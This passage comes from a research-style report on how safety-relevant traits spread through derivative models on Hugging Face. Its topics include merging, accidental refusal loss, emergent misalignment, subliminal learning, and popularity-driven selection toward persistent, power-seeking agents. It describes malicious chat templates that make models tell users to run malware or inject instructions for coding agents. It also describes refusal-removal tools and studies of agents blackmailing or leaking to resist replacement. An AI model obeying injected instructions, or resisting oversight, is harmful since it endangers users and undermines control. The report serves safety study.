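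People had downloaded the Darwin models about 96,600 times by 22 April 2026. About 33,000 of these downloads came from VIDRAFT's own repositories, and 63,600, or two thirds, came from conversions published by other accounts. VIDRAFT's page for Darwin-27B-Opus showed only 14,000 of that model's 44,500 downloads. Kim and colleagues call this level of use comparable to that of reasoning models from major laboratories, which is hard to accept because Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B alone had around 18 million downloads that June. Still, 96,600 downloads is a lot for merges that each took a few hours to make.

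### What merging does to safety training

None of the nine tests that Kim and colleagues used measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so their search did not select for refusals. It would have favored a recipe that weakened them while adding a point on science questions.

Hammoud and six colleagues examined this risk in a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". They tested several popular merging methods and found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. The merged models inherited their parents' misalignment along with their expertise. To address this, the researchers generated artificial questions about safety and about the parents' special subjects, then used both sets to guide methods that search for good merging weights, so that safety was scored like any other skill. Some later search methods also score safety. *EvoGM*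 (2026), for example, uses 16 datasets that cover safety, language and reasoning.

One parent can weaken refusals in a merged model even when the others still refuse. Suppose three people fine-tune a model that refuses harmful requests. Two leave a weight that supports refusals unchanged, and the third lowers it by 0.09 while removing refusals. An equal average lowers the weight by only 0.03, which may leave most refusals in place. TIES leaves the two unchanged parents out of the average, so the merged weight falls by the full 0.09, provided the change is large enough to survive trimming. This makes TIES better than equal averaging at preserving a skill that only one parent has, but also more likely to carry over one parent's missing refusals.

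Choudhary and colleagues tested which of two safety traits survives merging. They trained one copy of Gemma 3 1B to rate the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests even when the user disguised them. They then merged the two copies with equal weights.

| Model | Harm ratings correct | Disguised attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
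| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept refusing under every method, but they almost entirely lost the ability to rate harm. Plain averaging halved both parents' changes, yet the merge kept 88 per cent of the gain in refusals from training and only 16 per cent of the gain in harm rating. Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so the merged models had probably stopped answering in the required form as well as losing accuracy. They also inherited the refusing parent's caution and refused more harmless requests than the original did.

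The researchers attribute this to the size of the parents' changes. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated in direction, so they didn't cancel. But the refusing parent had trained on about 262,000 examples and the other on 9,000, and the refusing parent's changes were four to five times as large in every layer. Where the parents had changed a weight in opposite directions, the merged model followed the refusing parent's direction 73.5 per cent of the time.

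When the researchers retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples, its merges refused fewer attacks (58.8 per cent with plain averaging and 29.2 per cent with DARE-TIES). DARE-TIES now preserved harm rating better than any other merging method, but still got only 20 per cent of ratings right. Since harm rating remained poor under every method, dataset size can't be the only cause. The smaller dataset also weakened the refusing parent itself, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

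The experiment covered only one small model and one pair of traits. If the explanation holds more widely, the parent whose training moved the weights furthest from the base model tends to dominate the merge, whatever it learned. Here, that parent had learned to refuse. A parent trained at length to comply with everything might dominate in the same way, though Choudhary and colleagues didn't test one. Model cards seldom report how far a fine-tune has moved from its base, so someone who chooses parents by download count is unlikely to know which one will dominate.

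Merging can also restore safety. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals by accident. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that blending a fine-tuned model with its earlier version reduces this damage and still improves performance on the new task. Blending shrinks every change that fine-tuning made, including the accidental ones. The method requires no safety data, only the parent's weights, which are already on the hub.

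Blending a model with a version from before the developer's safety training weakens the effects of that training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B with their base models, the versions that existed before instruction training, in proportions from 10 to 90 per cent. Scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base model's share rose, then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat, at 60 to 62 per cent for Qwen.

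The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because the base model is already public and any blend is at least as safe as the base model. The flat knowledge scores suggest that blending reveals no hidden knowledge. But the base model is awkward to use, since it tends to continue a text when the user wants an answer. A blend that follows instructions well and seldom refuses could be more useful to someone with harmful aims than either parent, and knowledge tests don't measure that.

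### A small share of derivatives

Merges matter less to the hub as a whole than their history on the leaderboard suggests. They are much rarer than other derivatives, and their small share of popular models' downloads shrank between 2023 and 2025. Conversions uploaded by other accounts can hide some of their use, as the Darwin figures show, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

Merges also make up a small share of models with their refusals removed. In 10a Labs' count of such models, conversions outnumbered merges by about 15 to one.

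## Traits that spread without anyone choosing them

Because merges are rare, most derivatives have one parent and start with a copy of all its weights. A maker may want only the parent's skill at coding, but every other trait comes with it. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh worked out the mathematics of a similar effect in genetics in 1974 and called it hitch-hiking. A gene can become common because it lies close to a useful gene on the same chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit both. In animals and plants, chromosomes swap segments between generations, which gradually separates useful genes from their neighbors. Fine-tuning has no such step, so a bad trait stays with a good one unless further training happens to change it.

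Suppose 20 of 100 fine-tunes are good at coding and have four descendants each, while the other 80 have one each. Ten of the good coders and eight of the others have weak refusals, or 18 per cent of the total. If every descendant inherits its parent's refusal behaviour, 48 of the 160 descendants have weak refusals, or 30 per cent. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore 12 points, although nobody chose models for their refusals. Comparing models of similar coding ability would reveal this, because good coders with weak refusals have no more descendants than other good coders.

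### Refusals that weaken by accident

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and six colleagues showed that people can unintentionally weaken the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by training them further on harmless data. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, looked for a related effect in models that people download.

The researchers first ran a controlled test on six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They trained each one further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They then gave the models 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to flag hateful replies.

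| Model | Before the developer's chat training | Developer's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic. Forgetting their chat training may explain the increase in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which ended about as toxic as they were before that training. It cannot fully explain the increase in Gemma 2B, which ended well above its earlier level.

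Hawkins and colleagues also tested 12 community fine-tunes of the same six models, chosen from the most downloaded on Hugging Face. Eight were more toxic than their parent models and four were less toxic. Toxicity rose by more than two percentage points in only three, one of which its maker had deliberately uncensored. The largest rise, from 3.5 to 10.0 per cent, was in a fine-tune of Phi-3. None of the 12 model cards reported a safety test. Toxicity is only a rough guide to whether a model will refuse harmful requests, because a model can continue a hateful sentence and still decline to explain how to make a weapon.

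Researchers now assume that ordinary fine-tuning degrades a model's safety. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fine-tuning on film reviews, school mathematics and news articles as its baseline and tests remedies against it.

The best recent evidence from real hub models comes from *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026). In January 2026, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small base models. They picked 11 for their main tests, seven made from Llama 3.2 1B and four from Qwen3 1.7B, and compared them with the original chat models on 15 public benchmarks. Three other language models judged the answers by majority vote.

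| Fine-tune | What its maker trained it for | Change in safety score | Change in harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14 | −1 |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13 | −9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −6 | −2 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3 | +13 |
| hh_harmful | Following instructions, using harmful data | −3 | −19 |
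| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2 | +10 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −2 | −2 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1 | −1 |
| DynaGuard | Checking content against rules | 0 | −23 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instruction following | +6 | −1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18 | −30 |

The changes are in percentage points. Eight of the 11 models became less safe. Surprisingly, the model trained on content-safety data lost the most, while the one whose maker had removed its refusals lost only two points. The second result suggests that the measurement is crude. All three judges agreed on only 22 per cent of answers, and every model received a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some differences.

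Han and Takahashi report a mean fall of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that average includes Meta's own version from before chat training, which was 17 points less safe. Without that version and the refusal-removed model, the mean fall is 3.3 points, and without Aegis it is 1.1. The Qwen group became 0.7 points safer on average. In two further groups of four, fine-tunes of an 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 1.4 points and fine-tunes of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen lost 2.3.

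Real hub models therefore do lose safety by accident, but the loss is uneven and hard to predict from a fine-tune's purpose. Han and Takahashi chose their models by hand for variety, so their averages do not describe the hub as a whole. They also measured only one generation of derivatives. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that derivatives drift further from what the developer tested with each generation. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring the second and later generations.

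### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment. It appeared in about a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of questions, and disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

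On a hub, this could make a careless choice of training data much more harmful. Someone who fine-tuned a model on insecure code might publish a model that also gives dangerous advice, and people could build on it for its coding. But the effect is less consistent than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, a size few hobbyists can train. The models learned their intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of task performance.

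Small size may not reliably protect a model, however. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies the effect in three fine-tunes of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, including one trained on harmful medical advice. The size at which the effect appears may depend on the training data, since bad medical advice is more obviously harmful than a subtle coding flaw. The paper also cites earlier evidence that separately trained misaligned models change internally in similar directions. If so, merging two of them would not necessarily remove the misalignment, because averaging preserves changes that the parents share.

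These traits are also hard to measure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that quick recovery vanished when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual tests can make a loss of ability look like misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall scores could behave badly in very different ways.

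In all of this work, researchers induced the misalignment themselves. There appears to be no published case of a popular community model acquiring misalignment by accident and passing it to its descendants. Descendants would probably inherit it, though further training might strengthen or weaken it.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud and eight colleagues reported this in 2025 as "subliminal learning". In their main experiments, they gave a "teacher" model a preference, for example for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't in the required number format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. They found that misalignment could pass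 from teacher to student in the same way.

The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose its answers about animals depend on *a*, and its number sequences depend on *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* by 1, which also slightly changes its number sequences. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to imitate those sequences. Because they depend only on the sum, training raises both weights by 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. In another developer's model, number sequences and answers about animals might depend on entirely different weights, in which case imitating the sequences would not change those answers.

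Experiments mostly agree with this picture:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and a Llama student in a few per cent.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another developer.
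- *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a skill can pass too. A Qwen teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and students trained on the answers rose from about 27 per cent accuracy at letter counting to as much as 60. A student from a different base, Nvidia's Nemotron, did not improve.

The rule has exceptions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size and design, although none of the models had yet had chat training.

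Models on a hub usually share a base with other models. Han and Takahashi report that in January 2026 Hugging Face listed 845 fine-tunes, 617 adapters, 25 merges and 230 quantised copies of Llama 3.2 1B alone. They used this shared ancestry to repair models, computing a single correction from the original chat model and adding it to all the Llama fine-tunes, which raised the group's mean safety score by 8.5 points. Two derivatives of the same model can therefore be a suitable teacher and student even if neither maker planned it. Someone might use a refusal-removed Qwen3.5-9B to write thousands of coding examples, check them for anything offensive, and publish them as a dataset. Other people would then train their own copies of Qwen3.5-9B on it.

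Much of the imitation on the hub doesn't fit this pattern, though. Empero's fine-tune, for example, imitates models that don't share its base. Empero also let training change every weight, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA and disappears when training can change all the weights. That is only partly reassuring, because many hobbyists use LoRA.

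Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether such a trait survives repeated copying. They gave three copies of a small Qwen model a preference for owls, then used numbers generated by each copy to train a fresh copy of the original model. They repeated this for ten generations, training each new copy on numbers from the previous one. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, and the original model never did. The first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. After the first generation, the rate fell by about a tenth of its previous value each time.

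Removing the default system prompt cut the tenth-generation model's owl answers to zero. Measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction, and adding the student's own shift to the original model made the original mention owls. A test that used the wrong system prompt would have missed the trait.

This is good evidence that the trait persists in the laboratory, but the conditions were favourable. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the number filter, and they tested one harmless trait in one model. Each student also started from the original weights. A fine-tune on a hub typically already has its parent's traits, so subliminal learning matters mainly for datasets that pass between branches of a family. Nobody appears to have shown subliminal learning between real community models.

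### Malware under a popular label

Attackers have also used the popularity of certain kinds of model to spread harmful files. This differs from the other cases because the attacker chooses the trait, but the people who download the file don't. In the November 2026 scan of the whole hub, Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, all with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names.

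An account called Mir2k made two GGUF models with a Windows program hidden after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running GGUF models doesn't read. For the first few days the models answered normally. On 26 November Mir2k changed their chat templates, the small scripts that format each conversation before the model reads it, adding an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program, which steals passwords, records keystrokes and gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

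The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a small Qwen model. If a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. The agent could do this only if it had permission to run commands, which many users grant.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the title but explains in the text that fewer people may have been affected, since one person can download a file several times. Loading a file did no harm by itself, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the command that starts it.

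The account Mir2k seems to have chosen its repository names for their popularity. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), it created 14 repositories on 22 November, and 12 were empty placeholders named after models that people expected soon. The other two were named after Qwen3.5-9B and Inkling-2-Mini. The Qwen3.5-9B repository had 1,488 downloads after five days, far more than most models on the hub ever get. That suggests the name attracted people, unless the attacker inflated the count.

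Popularity figures could be inflated, as they probably were in an earlier attack. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the model card of an OpenAI release almost word for word and included a program that steals data, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). It reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these figures were probably artificial. Six related repositories had names similar to those of popular models. One was called Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF, the name of the stacked model that a hobbyist had trained on a single graphics card.

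This kind of malware spreads more through imitation and re-uploading than through models derived from an infected one. Merging or fine-tuning the weights would normally leave out the hidden program, though a copied chat template could keep its false instructions. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available through Ollama, with 173 downloads.

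### Why users rarely select against these traits

Users can avoid a bad trait only if they know about it, and model cards seldom help. Of the 2,688 derivatives that Han and Takahashi collected, only 147 (5.5 per cent) had cards that documented anything about safety, and those could include cards that advertised the removal of refusals. A derivative's card also tends to be shorter than its parent's. Fuller cards might not have helped, since the fine-tune with the largest fall in safety had a card that mentioned content safety.

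Most users can't test a model thoroughly. Han and Takahashi used 12,538 prompts and three judging models, and their results were still noisy. Most people try a model on a few tasks of their own, and someone who wants help with code has no reason to ask it for a phishing email. Hidden malware is also hard to notice, and ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs raised no alert on the live files.

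Users also have little reason to look for weakened refusals, because the harm usually falls on other people. But all four Qwen fine-tunes in the main tests answered fewer harmless requests than the original, by 9 to 30 points, and regular users would probably notice those unwanted refusals. If users abandon models that refuse too much and never notice those that refuse too little, a hub's models would come to have weaker refusals overall, even if accidental changes went in both directions. No study has tested whether downloads follow that pattern.

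## Agentic fine-tunes and whether their popularity favours power-seeking

Users notice much more readily when a model stops halfway through a job than when it refuses too little. They can therefore judge agentic behaviour for themselves, and many makers of fine-tunes now advertise it. If users keep copying the models that keep working until a task is done, the most copied models may eventually be ones that gather access and resources and resist interruption.

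### A fine-tune with 2,900 likes

The best-known example is a fine-tune of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model by an independent maker called Jackrong, who trained it on reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Featherless' *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled* (2026) dates its release to 27 February 2026. By spring it had about 2,880 likes on Hugging Face and 87,400 downloads in 30 days, and Jackrong's own GGUF conversion had another 167,000. The most-liked "uncensored" model in the 2025 list from Lin and colleagues had about a fifth as many likes.

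Jackrong calls the series Qwopus, and attackers used that name in May 2026 when they disguised malware as popular models. These are signs that one series is popular, but nobody appears to have counted agentic derivatives as a group or compared their downloads with those of other derivatives of similar age and size.

Jackrong, like Empero, used distillation. In strict distillation, the student model learns to match the probability its teacher gives every possible next word. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, notes that this requires the two models to share a vocabulary, which in practice limits the method to models of the same family. Someone who wants to imitate Claude usually has only its written output, so they train the student to reproduce that text.

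A student model learns less from an example of its teacher's text than from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that at one point in a task the teacher would read another file 60 per cent of the time, ask the user a question 30 per cent of the time and stop 10 per cent of the time. Matching probabilities gives the student all three figures at once. Each text example shows only one choice, so the student needs many examples to learn how often the teacher asks or stops. A dataset builder who keeps only finished tasks removes most examples of stopping.

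Jackrong used little text by professional standards. Jackrong's model card lists two datasets which, judging by their names, contain about 3,000 and 700 examples. It describes both as reasoning samples and doesn't mention tool use. Large laboratories use around a million prompts for this kind of training, according to Lambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*. He also writes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that distillation matters less than it used to because laboratories now gain more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successes. A few thousand examples can change how a model sets out its reasoning, but probably can't give it much of Claude's ability.

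### What the maker claims and what tests found

Jackrong claims "significantly improved" autonomy and stability for the distilled model over Alibaba's original. The distilled model reportedly ran for more than nine minutes without human help, waited for its tools to respond, read the results and corrected its mistakes, while the original often stalled. The evidence comes from two users whose results Jackrong put on the model card. One, sudoing, ran the model on a single graphics card. The other, Chris Klaus, tested several quantised Qwen3.5 models, and Jackrong concludes that only the distilled one called tools reliably.

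Some of the improvement may come from a change to the chat template rather than from Claude. The template in Alibaba's release crashed when it received a message in the "developer" role, which coding agents such as Claude Code often send. Jackrong's version accepts these messages. Judging by the card, the usual workarounds for the original also switched off its step-by-step reasoning. Anyone can replace a template, so a user who repaired Alibaba's might have had much of the benefit without any training.

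An outside test doesn't support the claim about tools. *Qwen3.5-27B Outperforms the 397B Model in Tool Calling*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that the original and a distilled version both passed all 15 scenarios in the ToolCall-15 test. But identical perfect scores can't show which is better, and Alibaba's much larger 397-billion-parameter model passed only 13.

Jackrong became more cautious about the early versions. In *Qwopus3.5-27B-v3*, he reports that the second distilled version solved three fewer programming problems than Alibaba's original and that the third solved two more. He also says that some of the reasoning in the second version's training data may have been fabricated rather than written by the supposed teacher. People who chose the model for the Claude name may therefore have got one trained on less of Claude's reasoning than they expected.

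Other favourable results come from people close to the project. Hessling (2026), in *Evaluating Qwopus3.6-27B v1-preview*, compared an early Qwopus fine-tune of Qwen3.6 with its base model on 16 prompts and found it 12.7 per cent faster. However, Hessling ran the fine-tune at about four bits per parameter and the base at about five, and a smaller file usually runs faster. Hessling mentions in *Qwopus3.6-27B v1-preview* working with Jackrong to find computing power for a bigger version. For the next release, *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2* reports 306 correct answers out of 350 on a general-knowledge test, nine more than the base. *Qwopus3.8-27B-Flash* reports a lower score than the base on a similar test, in exchange for quicker answers.

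Another independent maker ran the most informative agent tests and published unflattering results. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on about 1,000 to 1,600 records of successfully completed tasks, mostly from stronger models. The maker then tested the fine-tunes and the base model on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each model worked inside a harness, the program that gives a model its tools and returns their results to it.

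| Fine-tune | Test | Solved by base | Solved by fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackrong's second distilled version | HumanEval, 164 programming problems | 155 | 152 |
| Qwopus3.5-27B-v3 | HumanEval, 164 programming problems | 155 | 157 |
| Other maker's first version | Terminal-Bench in the OpenHands harness, 89 tasks | 22 | 31 |
| Other maker's second version | Terminal-Bench in the OpenHands harness, 89 tasks | 22 | 21 |
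| Other maker's first version | Terminal-Bench in the Pi harness, 89 tasks | 38 | 25 |
| Other maker's second version | Terminal-Bench in the Pi harness, 89 tasks | 38 | 36 |

The maker trained separate versions for each harness and ran each test once. Switching the base model's harness from OpenHands to Pi raised its score by 16 tasks, more than any fine-tune gained or lost. The second Pi version scored two tasks below the base, but this means little because it had one hour per task and the base had three. The maker found it better at breaking work into steps, but also more inclined to keep exploring until time ran out.

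Distillation can also damage a student. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a LessWrong post, reports that Qwen models trained on ordinary chat answers by Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 got worse at mathematics that needs long reasoning. The training gave them an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they used badly. A little further training on their own earlier answers usually restored most of the lost ability. Training on only the final answers, without the reasoning, also did less damage, whereas Jackrong trained on both.

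Ordinary benchmarks can exaggerate gains too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that fine-tunes of a Qwen mathematics model beat their base by 27 percentage points on average, but that most of the gap disappeared once the base had also adapted to the type of question. Some gains from distillation by strong teachers persisted. Fine-tunes like Jackrong's probably do change how a model works through a task, but there is little evidence that they reliably finish more tasks than their base models.

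### Tool use and removed refusals in one model

Nous Research was training models to use tools long before the Claude imitations appeared. Its Hermes fine-tunes learned a fixed format for requesting a tool and reading the result, and Alibaba's documentation for Qwen3 recommends that format. The format thus spread from a derivative to a large developer's base models without any transfer of weights.

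Hermes models also refuse relatively few requests. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) describe Hermes 3, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1, as designed to give users substantial control. They used it to write training examples because they wanted a model with little or no safety training.

Other people add the second trait, a lack of refusals, afterwards. Someone ran the refusal-removal program Heretic on Jackrong's distilled Qwen3.5 model, and the converter mradermacher published GGUF copies of the result. Those copies had 24,400 downloads in 30 days and nine likes, against 167,000 downloads and 663 likes for Jackrong's own GGUF files. The two versions share a base, a teacher and a file format, so comparing them is close to what a test of selection needs. On these figures, most people who wanted the agentic model did not seek out the version without refusals.

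The comparison is imperfect because Jackrong had a following and a detailed model card, while the altered model came later and from a different account. Likes are also public, which may discourage people from liking an uncensored model. Even so, 24,400 downloads is a lot for a hobbyist's edit, and the edit shows that distillation and refusal removal are easy to combine.

### From persistence to power-seeking in five steps

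The argument that popularity favours power-seeking runs as follows:

1. Derivatives differ in how persistently they pursue a task, and they pass the difference on.
2. Users prefer models that finish tasks without stopping, asking or refusing.
3. Preferred models get more copies and more descendants.
4. Persistence and resourcefulness therefore become more common.
5. In a capable enough agent, these traits shade into power-seeking, which means acquiring access, resources or influence beyond what the task needs, or resisting correction.

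Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the general case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), before model hubs hosted many agents. He argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. His main concern is companies and militaries that adopt whatever works best to keep up with their rivals.

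He illustrates this with a fictional story in which companies give their agents both goals and limits. One firm forbids its agent to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm forbids its agent only from getting caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so it does at least as well and sometimes better. Rivals copy it, and the stricter agent becomes less common. In his account, evolution depends on the number of generations, and software generations could be very short. He contrasts this with an optimistic story in which one careful laboratory supplies the whole market and its intentions shape nearly every agent. A model hub, with thousands of independent makers, is much closer to the first story.

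*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Its examples include AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems, whether or not the AIs intend to expand their influence. On this definition, a fine-tune that many people adopt and few can supervise is already somewhat selfish. This makes it easier to conclude that popularity favours selfish fine-tunes, but the conclusion is weaker because it doesn't imply that any model wants power.

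### Whether users choose the behaviour or the advertisement

Step 2 assumes that users respond to what a model does, but most see its name, card and like count first. Two other accounts have uploaded what appears to be Jackrong's model, with nearly the same card and the same claims. TearDropAi's copy had one download in a month and dotkaio's had three, while the original had 163,328 in a separate one-month count. Some gap is unsurprising because nobody needs a copy when the original is on the same site, but behaviour can hardly explain a difference that large between models that should behave almost identically.

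However, people do learn from using models, and they share what they find. A user reported the nine-minute run on Jackrong's model card, where others could read about it before choosing a model. A model that froze in every coding agent would soon get a bad reputation. So selection for advertised persistence can become selection for real persistence, though more weakly and with a delay.

Users also have a practical reason to prefer less cautious agents. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using tasks that lead to harm and harmless versions of the same tasks. The open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5 to 91.6 per cent of cases and completed at least 91.8 per cent of the harmless tasks. Five proprietary configurations carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6 per cent of cases, but three of them completed only 24 to 66 per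 cent of the harmless tasks. Someone trying both groups on everyday tasks would see only the difference in how many harmless tasks they completed.

But users want a finished task, and persistence helps only up to a point. The second Pi version kept working and ran out of time. Jackrong's later releases aim for shorter reasoning and quicker answers, which suggests that the audience dislikes models that go on too long. If users avoid models that waste effort, selection could favour models that take the shortest route, which may involve skipping a safety check but seldom involves accumulating resources.

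### What later versions inherit

Some derivatives do pass their weights on. In *qwen 3.5 27B v1*, leobobo names Jackrong's second distilled version as the parent of a further fine-tune. But for the main line of Qwopus models, Jackrong started again from Alibaba's new weights with each release. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, testers were already evaluating fine-tunes of Qwen3.6 in April, and Qwen3.8 appeared in August. Each restart discarded any traits or accidental damage that had built up in the old weights.

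Another maker reused Jackrong's recipe, training Qwen3.6-27B on about 14,000 Claude reasoning examples "following the methodology by Jackrong", according to *Qwen3.6-27B — Claude Opus Reasoning Distilled · GGUF*. The parent label on the hub would record only Alibaba's model, so a researcher who used these labels to count models derived from Jackrong's work would miss this one.

Training a model on another model's outputs passes on less of that model's behaviour than copying its weights does. The AI company CTGT distilled a DeepSeek model into OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and reports, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, that DeepSeek's political censorship did not transfer. The two models had different starting weights, and the training data contained nothing politically sensitive to China. By the same reasoning, a Qwen model trained on Claude's coding examples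 should pick up Claude's way of coding but not necessarily its caution, since the examples rarely include situations that call for caution.

Training data can also create an unwanted trait anew in every generation. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three open-weight models on harmless web-browsing tasks and then tested them on harmless and harmful ones.

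| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

All three models became more useful and more dangerous, but in different ways. Llama lost most of its refusals. Qwen refused more harmful tasks than before but also carried out four times as many, so it must have become better at the tasks it didn't refuse. Harm also increased when Hahm and colleagues trained models to act by writing code, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama could still refuse. When they forced each of its answers to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but completed less than half as many harmless ones.

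This change belongs to the modification term of the Price equation. Thousands of makers who train on records of successful tasks could push agents in the same direction even if users had no preference, so a rise in compliant agents on the hub would not by itself support the argument from popularity.

### Obedience and power-seeking

A model that never refuses a request is more obedient to its user, whereas a power-seeking model pursues something the user didn't ask for. The harmful tasks in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues measure obedience, since someone asked the model to do them. If users select for obedient models, they might even select against models that resist being switched off.

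Del Pinal and colleagues found this trade-off when they trained models to follow one of three sets of written principles. The first described a virtuous agent with its own projects and a sense of dignity, the second a subordinate agent that accepts human authority, and the third a generally helpful and harmless assistant. They tested whether the models would endorse 779 statements on topics such as gaining power or escaping oversight. They also placed agents built on larger models in 240 office scenarios where staff emails revealed a plan to replace the agent or reduce its access. They recorded whether the agent acted against the plan, for instance by bargaining, leaking information or blackmail.

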